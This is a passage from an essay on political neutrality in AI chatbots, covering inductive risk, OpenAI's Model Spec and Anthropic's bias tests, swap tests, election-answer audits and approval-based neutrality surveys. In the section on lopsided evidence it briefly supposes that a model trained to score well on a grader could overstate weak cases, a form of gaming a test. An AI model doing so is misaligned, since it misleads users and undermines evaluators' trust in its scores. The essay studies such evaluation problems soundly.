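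The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* says the June draft would let officials run these tests unannounced and keep their methods secret unless they penalised the contractor. A vendor could then have to satisfy a definition of bias it had never seen. The clause may change again, because *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow. OMB's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

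### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known objection to the value-free ideal is that nobody can state a fact without first deciding how much evidence is enough. "Inductive risk" is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner made the argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. It has five steps:

1. Evidence almost never makes a claim about the world certain.
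2. Anyone who asserts such a claim must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to assert the claim if it is false, and to withhold it if it is true.
4. How bad each error would be is a question of values.
5. Asserting a claim about the world therefore involves a value judgement.

Brown gives the example of regulators testing a chemical. If they demand too little evidence of safety, people may be poisoned, and if they demand too much, companies face pointless rules. Even particle physicists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Before announcing the Higgs boson, they waited for data so extreme that chance would produce them about once in 3.5 million tries if the particle did not exist. Many fields accept far weaker evidence, partly because waiting for more is expensive.

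The same reasoning applies to the sentence "raising the minimum wage costs jobs". Suppose the evidence gives it a probability p, and a chatbot can either assert it or hold back. If the chatbot asserts it and it is false, some users will oppose a raise that would have helped low-paid workers without costing any jobs. Call the cost of that error F. If the chatbot holds back and the sentence is true, some users will support a raise without knowing that people will lose work. Call the cost of that error M. The expected cost of asserting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of holding back is p × M. Asserting is therefore the better choice when

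p > F / (F + M)

In a hypothetical example, two developers agree that p is 0.70. Developer A thinks a missed warning is three times as bad as a false alarm, and Developer B thinks the reverse.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of a missed warning (M) | 3 | 1 |
| Probability needed to assert | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Expected cost of asserting | 0.30 | 0.90 |
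| Expected cost of holding back | 2.10 | 0.70 |
| Better choice | Assert | Hold back |

The developers have the same evidence and neither has made a factual mistake, but their chatbots give different answers. A developer who considered the two errors equally bad would need a probability of 0.50, but treating them as equally bad is also a value judgement.

The argument has less force when the evidence is strong. If p were 0.95, both developers would assert the sentence, and if it were 0.10, both would hold back. Their values affect the decision only when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. A developer would need extreme values to hold back on a claim that is almost certain, so inductive risk does not turn every fact into a matter of opinion.

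### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A chatbot could likewise say that job losses are about 70% likely, and users who share A's or B's values could apply their own thresholds. This would also fit the executive order's requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty.

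Rudner had anticipated this reply. Saying that the probability is 0.70 is another claim, and someone has to judge that the evidence supports it well enough to report. Douglas added that researchers also face inductive risk earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. Holding population fixed in a minimum-wage study is one such choice. If it raised the estimate from 0.70 to 0.80, it would take Developer B past the threshold of 0.75. The chatbot could give a probability for its probability, but that number would need the same kind of judgement.

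A probability also has to be attached to a definite claim. "Costs jobs" would be true even if only one worker were laid off, so someone must decide how many lost jobs are worth mentioning.

Rudner and Douglas show that probabilities are not free of values, but Jeffrey's advice to report them is still good for a chatbot. A probability leaves the user most of the decision that a flat assertion would make for them. A range is often better. If the chatbot says 60% to 80%, a user who shares B's values learns that the evidence is too uncertain to settle the matter by B's standard.

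### Values as evidence and values as standards of proof

A developer who accepts that values play some part still cannot have its model say whatever suits the developer. Douglas distinguishes between using values in place of evidence and using them to decide how much evidence to require. Brown's example of the first is someone who denies climate change because they dislike regulation, and who therefore lacks what Douglas calls detached objectivity. A regulator who wants strong proof before declaring a chemical safe can be fully detached, because the regulator's values affect how much proof is required and not how the data are interpreted.

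In the minimum-wage example, Developer B is free to require a probability of 0.75 before its chatbot asserts that an increase reduces employment, but it must not let its wish for higher wages lead it to report the probability as 0.20.

A chatbot that never says "costs jobs" might be following a demanding standard or a political preference, and an observer may not be able to tell which. One way to find out is to ask what evidence would change the answer. B's chatbot should assert the sentence once the probability passes 0.75. If it still held back at 0.95, B's stated standard would not explain why. Publishing the standard in advance would also help, because B could not then quietly raise it whenever an unwelcome result appeared.

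Brown thinks scientists have a duty to make these value judgements, because research involves many choices on which reasonable people could differ, and ignoring the consequences of those choices would be reckless. This is persuasive for a regulator who has to approve or ban a chemical, but less so for a chatbot, which can often leave the decision to the person asking. Brown's argument shows that somebody should weigh the two errors, but not that the developer should.

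### Neutrality relative to an aim

Inductive risk concerns whether to assert a single claim. A chatbot also has to choose which true claims to include, and evidence alone isn't enough to make that choice either. A later draft of *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown 2024) examines this problem in search engines.

Phillips-Brown defines neutrality relative to a system's aim. If the law requires an agency to distribute vaccines to save the most lives, and the agency withholds them from provinces that a rival party governs, it is not neutral, because a value outside its aim has affected what it does. A search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no other value affects how it ranks pages.

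He argues that no search engine can meet this standard, because relevance has several dimensions and there is no single right way to weigh them. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, but also covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, which few people discuss. Another explains hurricanes only briefly, but also covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes, while the second covers more popular and more closely related topics. Relevance alone does not determine which page should come first, so the ranking must also depend on some other value.

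One objection is that the searcher's purpose can decide how to weigh the dimensions of relevance. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said it was because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know about Sutton's character, but Sutton explained his choice of target, so different pages would be relevant to each man. Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on purpose, but denies that purpose always settles how to weigh the dimensions.

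He notes that his account also applies to search engines that use AI to answer a question directly, so it applies to chatbots that look things up. If a short answer about the minimum wage has room for five effects, the chatbot could choose the largest, the best established or the most discussed, and these would often be different effects. A chatbot has the advantage of being able to ask about the user's purpose. A café owner planning next year's wages and a voter reading about a ballot measure need different facts. Knowing which of them is asking leaves the chatbot with fewer choices to make, though still some.

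The account is less useful for deciding what a chatbot's aim should be. A chatbot whose declared aim was to promote one party could do so without letting in values from outside that aim, and so pass this test of neutrality. The test is useful only if the chatbot is first required to have the right aim, such as informing the user.

In the 2023 draft, Phillips-Brown distinguishes bias that makes a system fail by its own standards from bias that comes from other values, so he does not conclude that all search engines are equally bad. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals that deserved higher rankings. Google failed by its own standard of relevance, and people can object to that without a perfect definition of relevance.

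### Audits of election facts and sources

A chatbot meant to keep to the facts also fails by that standard if it gives the wrong date for an election. The standard should be easiest to meet on questions about how to vote, because election offices publish the answers and both parties accept them.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of such questions before the November midterms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. Dewey Square Group, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors serious enough that someone relying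 on them might miss a deadline or turn up to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny.

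NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pushed. Choosing a candidate depends on values as well as facts, so those chatbots did not leave the value judgments to the user.

An answer can be accurate and still rely on partisan sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested for this in September 2026 with prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. About one answer in 13 (7.7%) named no source in its text except a partisan site.

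ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Claude cited them in 50%. ChatGPT did much better than Claude on voting logistics but worse on sources, which suggests that results on one don't reliably predict results on the other. The figures for individual chatbots are rough, since each gave only 24 answers. NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites, so the overall rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. The company also sells a browser extension that addresses the problem it found.

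The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. A chatbot that cited whatever local coverage it could find would therefore have leaned left without anyone intending it.

People can also publish material to influence chatbots. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* investigation of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

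Companies seem to have some control over this. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin targeting key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. To keep such sites out, a company has to decide what counts as a genuine local newspaper. Excluding every site with a political owner would also exclude some genuine local newspapers. If the company excluded only sites with false reports, it would let through a partisan site that printed nothing but true stories about one candidate.

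## The view that objectivity means the same rules for everyone

A company deciding which local news sites its chatbot may cite could write a rule, for example one that excludes every site that hides its owner, and apply it to left-leaning and right-leaning sites alike. People might still object to the rule, but they would have less reason to suspect an employee of bending it to favour one party. This is the appeal of rule-based objectivity, in which the rules give the same result no matter who applies them.

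### Why people trust fixed rules

In Douglas's account, which borrows from Megill, using the same rules for everyone makes the people who apply them interchangeable. Two teachers may give the same essay different marks, but they will give a multiple-choice test the same score if they use the same answer key.

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a related ideal, "mechanical objectivity", which arose in the nineteenth century. Scientists tried to remove personal discretion from the images they published and rely on mechanical reproduction instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that trust in such routines lets science work on a scale too large for people to rely on knowing one another. In its political example, President Nixon tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would no longer depend on party bargaining. The federal minimum wage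 has no such link, so it can stay at $7.25 while prices rise.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter explained why officials adopt rules like these. He studied British actuaries in the mid-nineteenth century, French state engineers throughout that century, and the US Army Corps of Engineers from 1920 to 1960. He argued that commerce and administration needed numbers first, and that their use of measurement influenced the natural sciences rather than the other way around.

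He also argued that fixed quantitative rules are a sign of weakness. Officials whose judgement the public respects can rely on it. Officials who lack status, political support or a united profession behind them have to show that their decisions are not personal, so they use methods that outsiders can inspect. Victorian accountants resisted standard rules because they wanted to protect their expert judgement.

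Rules that officials adopt for this reason are not necessarily fair. Porter wrote that a decision made by explicit rules "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". The Army Corps of Engineers and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both used cost-benefit analysis, and each designed its analyses to favour its own interests.

### Whether AI companies are in the same position

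AI companies resemble Porter's officials in some ways. Nobody elected them, and they answer political questions for people of differing political views who distrust them. OpenAI's explanations of its policy resemble those in Porter's book. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI says it published its guidance on political topics "so anyone can see for themselves". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why its models prioritize instructions in a fixed order. If the company trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

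OpenAI and Anthropic published numerical tests of political bias within five weeks of each other, in October and November 2025, a few months after the executive order on ideological neutrality. Porter's account would lead one to expect this, but the timing does not establish the motive. Anthropic had been reporting bias assessments of its models since February, before the order.

In other ways the companies are much stronger than Porter's officials, who opened their decisions to scrutiny because they could not defend them otherwise. An AI company writes its own rules, revises them when it likes and decides how much to publish. Its rules can protect users from one employee's whims, but they do little to protect users from the company itself.

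### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) deals with politics mainly in a chapter called "Seek the truth together". The instructions vary with the kind of question:

- For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer that the evidence best supports.
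- For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance.
- For a question about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as slavery, it should say clearly that the practice is wrong.
- If a user asks for an argument for one side, it should generally write one.

OpenAI says the model must never pursue an agenda of its own. It counts selective emphasis as a way of doing so. It also counts refusing to discuss controversial topics, because refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Fisher and colleagues make a similar argument that silence favours the stronger side.

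OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each. It should give each view space according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it, and OpenAI does not say which should take priority.

OpenAI has changed its rules since the first edition of the Model Spec in May 2024, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the February 2025 revision, which added "Seek the truth together". Under the October 2025 edition, a model should make the case for taxes if a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and OpenAI lists declining to persuade as a violation.

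OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, one in December 2025 that mainly concerned teenagers and one in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second could affect answers to loaded questions such as "Why do minimum-wage increases always destroy jobs?" Neither announcement mentions a change to the rules on political neutrality.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar rules for political topics. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should prefer neutral words to loaded ones. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent multiple perspectives. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough to pass an "ideological Turing test", meaning that people who hold a view would recognise and support Claude's description of it.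 Anthropic has also rewarded the model in training for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Anthropic sets out how Claude should generally behave in a constitution, which it also uses in training. In January 2026 the company replaced the earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This was a step away from rule-based objectivity, because two readers who understand the same reasons can still apply them differently. It also departs from Porter's pattern, since a company under suspicion chose to rely more on judgement.

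Anthropic and OpenAI apply the same political rules to everyone who uses their own chatbots, but those rules don't always apply in products that other businesses build on their models. Anthropic does not require these businesses to follow its list. OpenAI lets them override the default of objectivity, and gives the example of a developer who tells the model to argue against affirmative action. The person using that product may not know about the instruction.

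Both sets of rules also need interpretation, unlike the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Whoever applies them must decide which views are "significant", which sources are "reliable" or where "reasonable people can disagree". *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed their makers' published rules, with other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against the constitution of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but the scores suggest that writing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI has since built its own test of the same kind, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

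### The swap test

A simple way to check whether a model treats people alike is to swap something that should not matter and see whether the result changes.

One version of this view holds that the answer should stay the same when the person asking changes. In OpenAI's example, Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and if he gets five out of five, so should she. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to politics, and holds that objectivity should be "invariant to prompt slant". The model may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not depend on the user's politics.

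Another version swaps what the person asks for, and so tests even-handedness. Here the content of the answer should change but its quality should not. Let r be a request, s(r) the same request with the political sides exchanged, and Q(r) the quality of the model's answer to r. Exchanging the sides twice must give back the original request, so s(s(r)) = r. The model passes on this pair if

|Q(r) − Q(s(r))| ≤ ε

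where ε is the largest difference that the tester is willing to ignore.

Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17, and another asks for one arguing that it should not. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts that the increase would reduce poverty but raise joblessness, so both essays can cite it. Each can also cite a serious study, the first by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues and the second by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. A model therefore has the material for two equally good essays. The marks below are invented and out of ten, with ε set to 1.

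| | Essay for $17 | Essay against $17 | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 0 | Pass |
| Model B | 9 | 6 | 3 | Fail |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 0 | Pass |

Model B might have written the second essay as a few bullet points with a warning that many economists disagree. Model C passes with two poor essays, and a model that refused both requests would also pass. Testers therefore need other measures too. Anthropic's version, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests, also records refusals.

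Averaging across topics can also hide failures. If Model B favoured the other side by three points on gun control, its average lean across the two topics would be zero, even though it had failed on both.

### Lopsided evidence, uneven pairs and shared framing

The $17 pair works because each side has good evidence. Suppose the two requests were instead to argue that a $17 minimum wage would reduce poverty and that it would increase poverty. The first essay could cite the Congressional Budget Office, while the second would have to explain why the office's average estimate is wrong. An honest model would probably write a weaker second essay. Anthropic's automated grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, so it might give that model a lower score. Training a model to score well could therefore lead it to overstate weak cases or understate strong ones.

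A tester could instead compare each essay with the best honest essay that anyone could write for that side. If the best possible essays would earn a 9 and a 6, a model whose essays earned those scores would have served both sides equally well. But someone would have to decide that the best essay for the weaker side deserves a 6, and that requires the kind of judgement about evidence that a fixed rule was supposed to avoid.

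The tester also has to decide which requests are mirror images. The opposite of raising the minimum wage to $17 could be keeping it at $7.25, lowering it or abolishing it. If the tester pairs $17 with abolition, the first proposal has a bill in Congress behind it and the second is much more radical. A model might hedge more in the essay on abolition because the proposal is radical, not because it is right-wing. Many disputes also have more than two sides. Democrats who want $15 disagree with Democrats who want $20, and swapping left and right doesn't test whether a model treats those two groups alike.

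OpenAI's test has five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, but some of its examples don't match closely. The mildly liberal question about the border is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the south. The mildly conservative one is what the biggest costs of an open border are. Good answers would differ in more than their politics, because the first question is about motives and the second is about a policy's effects. OpenAI reports that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. With pairs like these, that difference could come from the questions as well as the models.

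Even with well-matched pairs, a model can favour one side through what both answers have in common. Suppose both minimum-wage essays treat the issue as a question of how best to help poor families. One says a raise would increase their pay, and the other says it would put them out of work. Neither mentions the freedom of employers and workers to agree on a wage, which for some opponents is the main point. The essays could still be equal in length, evidence and courtesy. The difference between their scores would then be zero, because a fault that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the difference. A model that framed every issue in terms of economic freedom could pass in the same way.

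Anthropic's requirement that each side should recognise its own view could catch some of this. Checking that requirement properly means asking people on each side, or trusting an automated grader in their place.

### Values inside the rules

Douglas's central objection is that fixed rules keep out personal whim but not values, and Nixon's use of the consumer-price index is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that such an index assumes that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, which is a controversial ethical claim. Tying social security increases to the index took party bargaining out of them but made them depend on that assumption.

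The Model Spec contains values of this kind. OpenAI had to decide that euthanasia is an open question and slavery is not. Few people would dispute those two examples, but OpenAI also has to draw a line between them, and people will disagree about cases near it. OpenAI admits that its approach may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. It defends neutrality by appealing to another value, people's autonomy in forming their own opinions.

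Douglas also partly answers her own objection by suggesting that setting up a procedure may make its values more apparent, so people can examine them.

OpenAI's sample answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" shows how publishing examples can help. The answer gives roughly equal space to each side and ends without a verdict. The case for higher taxes includes a moral argument, that wealthier people have a greater ability to contribute. The case against consists entirely of economic effects, such as lower investment and money leaving the country. Many opponents would add that people have a right to keep what they earn. Because OpenAI published the example, a critic can point out the missing argument and ask OpenAI to include it. If a model had learned to omit such arguments only from the preferences of the people who rated answers during training, outsiders would have to infer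 the habit from many answers.

OpenAI says public input shaped parts of its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec, so objections can have some effect. But visible rules are useful to critics only if the rules affect what the model does. If a model would give the same answer without a particular rule, winning an argument about the rule's wording changes nothing for users. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

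### Whether a written definition makes a difference

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* provides some evidence on this, although the models it studied were grading articles, not answering users. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, and xAI presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. The researchers had Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians, using a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

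All four graders, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Across the graders, 39% of ratings for Grokipedia's articles indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia's were more favorable to politicians who support gay rights.

The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. But when each grader rated 200 of the articles again without the definition, 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same and 93.8% kept the same direction. This suggests that the definition had little effect on the comparison between the encyclopedias.

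About one rating in seven changed when the definition was removed, which is only weak evidence that the definition had little influence on the graders. The remaining instructions still described a fully neutral article as one with a neutral tone and "balanced treatment of controversies", which is part of the definition. The researchers also did not repeat the ratings with the definition left in, so it is unclear how many would have changed anyway. The definition could have altered anywhere from none of the ratings to about one in seven.

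Some agreement would also occur by chance. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral in the main study, and two sets of random ratings with that share of neutral ones would agree on about three-quarters of the articles.

The definition did not make the graders interchangeable. Using the same wording, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude 25%. All four graders gave the same rating to 24% of articles, though their ratings were within a point of one another 88% of the time. They seem to have differed mainly in how much imbalance it took for them to rate an article as biased, and the definition set no threshold.

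The graders would probably agree more often under a stricter rule, such as one that counts an article as biased if it contains three or more judgemental adjectives. But an article could then leave out a politician's worst scandal and still count as neutral.

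## The view that a neutral answer is one that opposing sides approve

Another way to check an answer to a contested question is to show it to people on each side and ask whether they accept it. On this view, an answer about the minimum wage is neutral if supporters and opponents of an increase both approve of it. This check could catch omissions, since a politician's opponents would probably notice if an article left out the politician's worst scandal.

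### Agreement between independent judges

The view is related to concordant objectivity, Douglas's name for agreement among people who judge a matter without discussing it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave this kind of agreement a central place in science. He held that "observation sentences", such as "It is raining", connect theories to experience. Every competent speaker who witnesses the scene must give the same verdict on such a sentence. "I'm hungry" does not qualify, because it reports a feeling that other witnesses do not share.

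Voters will never all agree on a $15 minimum wage, however competent they are, but those who disagree might still agree that an answer describes the dispute fairly. In 2025 Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used this idea to define neutrality. Under his definition, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side says so. He called this "maximum equal approval" and modelled it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. He did not call it objectivity, a concept he considers too incoherent to be useful.

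Unlike Quine's witnesses, who agree about the weather, Stray's judges agree about an answer, so their agreement is not direct evidence that the answer is right about jobs or poverty.

### What neutrality is for

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defend the definition by appealing to the purpose of neutrality. Drawing on research on mediation, they take that purpose to be keeping the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source of political information that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. If supporters of a higher minimum wage used one chatbot and opponents used another, supporters might never hear estimates of lost jobs, and opponents might never hear estimates of reduced poverty.

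They accept that there are good arguments for AI systems that promote a cause, and claim only that society also needs some that people on all sides trust. They also note that a mediator with close ties to one party can sometimes succeed, so trust does not always depend on neutrality.

This purpose is why they want approval to be both high and equal. If approval is low, few people will trust the system, and if it is unequal, one side will go elsewhere. They also draw on Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own position in society. People who did not know which side of a dispute they would be on would have no reason to favour either.

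In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people who approved of an answer also tended to say they could trust the AI that wrote it and would use it again. But they gave all these ratings on one screen after reading one short answer, so the survey cannot show whether the trust would last through months of use.

### How maximum equal approval works

Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the first group's average approval of the answer and s₂(x, y) the second group's, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

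Start by discarding every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer pleases one group more and the other group at least as much. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). Nobody can replace one of them with an answer that pleases one group more without pleasing the other less. Then choose the answer on the frontier with the least imbalance between the groups:

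y* = argmin f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), for y in P(x)

Here f measures the imbalance, and "argmin" means the answer that makes f smallest. Stray and colleagues mainly use the absolute difference, f = |s₁ − s₂|.

Some averages from the survey show how this works. A "default" answer is one a model wrote with instructions only about length and formatting. The balanced answers came from GPT, which was told to present both sides.

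| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Difference | On the frontier of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's answer has the same gap between the two sides' scores as the balanced answer, but each side rates it 0.08 lower, so it is off the frontier. Claude's and GPT's answers stay on the frontier because liberals rate them slightly higher than the balanced answer. Of the three answers on the frontier, the balanced one has the smallest gap, so it ranks as the most neutral. If answers didn't have to be on the frontier, a refusal that annoyed both sides equally would count as perfectly neutral.

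The table is only an illustration, because Stray and colleagues pick a winner for each issue separately. An answer that does badly on average can still win on some issues. GPT's default, for example, has the largest difference in the table but won on three of the 20 survey issues.

The choice of f can also matter. Suppose only two answers are on the frontier, one scoring 0.80 with the first group and 0.60 with the second, and the other scoring 0.59 and 0.61. Minimising the plain difference selects the second answer, which lowers the first group's score by 0.21 and raises the second group's by only 0.01. Maximising the lower of the two scores selects the first answer. Stray and colleagues show that the rules agree if the frontier has no gaps and each side has some answer that it likes better than the other side does, because the frontier then crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one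 point. Real surveys test only a few answers, so gaps are likely, but in this survey the balanced answer won equally often under all three versions of f that they tried.

### A survey of 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are sharply divided, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they picked a "canonical question", based on earlier opinion polls, that divides people into two sides. For the minimum wage, the question was whether to raise the federal minimum to $15 an hour.

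They then took 10 prompts per issue from Reddit and lightly edited them. The prompts ranged from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One minimum-wage prompt was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which shortened the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a neutral close. The researchers set a limit of about 150 words and varied which side came first.

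The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers published the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. On their scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the approval statement and 0.75 means agreeing, so the balanced answer's average of just under 0.70 is mild approval.

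On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. The GPT and Gemini defaults won on three issues each, and the Claude default won on two. The winner on any single issue is less certain than the overall pattern, because each type of answer got only about 90 ratings per side on each issue, if the sides were roughly equal in size.

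On average, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued their own side. Conservatives gave balanced answers 0.68 and answers on their own side 0.74, while liberals gave 0.69 and 0.75, a drop of about 8% for each group. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the drop was 2% or less. People seem able to recognise an answer as fair even when they would have preferred a partisan one.

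Approval fell much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues say the balanced answers were not biased, since each side always got a paragraph, and that people objected to seeing the other side at all. Some participants did say this, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But paragraphs of equal length can contain arguments of unequal strength, so the design does not rule out a weaker case for one side on abortion or police funding.

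Liberals generally rated the default answers higher than conservatives did. The average difference was 0.12 for GPT, 0.10 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude, but only 0.01 for Grok. Conservatives rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did, so it's unlikely that they simply liked AI less.

The lean also changed with the subject. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most default answers pleased conservatives more. Grok's average lean was near zero, but its default answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

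Emotionally or politically charged prompts lowered approval, especially for default answers. A test that uses only neutral survey questions would therefore overstate how well models do with angry users. But participants were judging replies to other people's questions. A supporter of the $15 minimum wage probably wouldn't ask how it could benefit anyone, and might want something different from the answer than the person who did ask.

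### How Americans perceive slant

An earlier survey asked people whether answers favoured one party, not whether they approved of them. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College ran it with Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall of Stanford; Hall also advises Forum AI. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

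The questions were more direct than the Reddit prompts. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes the one on wages: "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?" Participants compared two models' answers to the same question. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says they chose which answer was more biased, or said that both or neither were, and identified the direction of any bias.

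Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. On a scale where zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a lean towards Democrats, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17. Participants saw a Democratic lean in its answers to 27 questions and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with no slant on 21 questions, a Democratic lean on six and a Republican lean on three.

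Two answers about the death penalty show what participants were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw this as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no consensus.

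Across the models, an instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans. People also considered the neutral answers better and were more willing to use the model. These answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a cautious tone, which is very easy for a developer to add but gives the user almost no information.

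Slant and approval are different measures. An empty answer has no slant, but few people would approve of it. This may partly explain why the two surveys had different results for Grok. In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall reports that Grok was the most left-leaning of the major models in a later run of the slant survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Stray and colleagues found its approval almost even. The surveys also used different versions of Grok and different prompts, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

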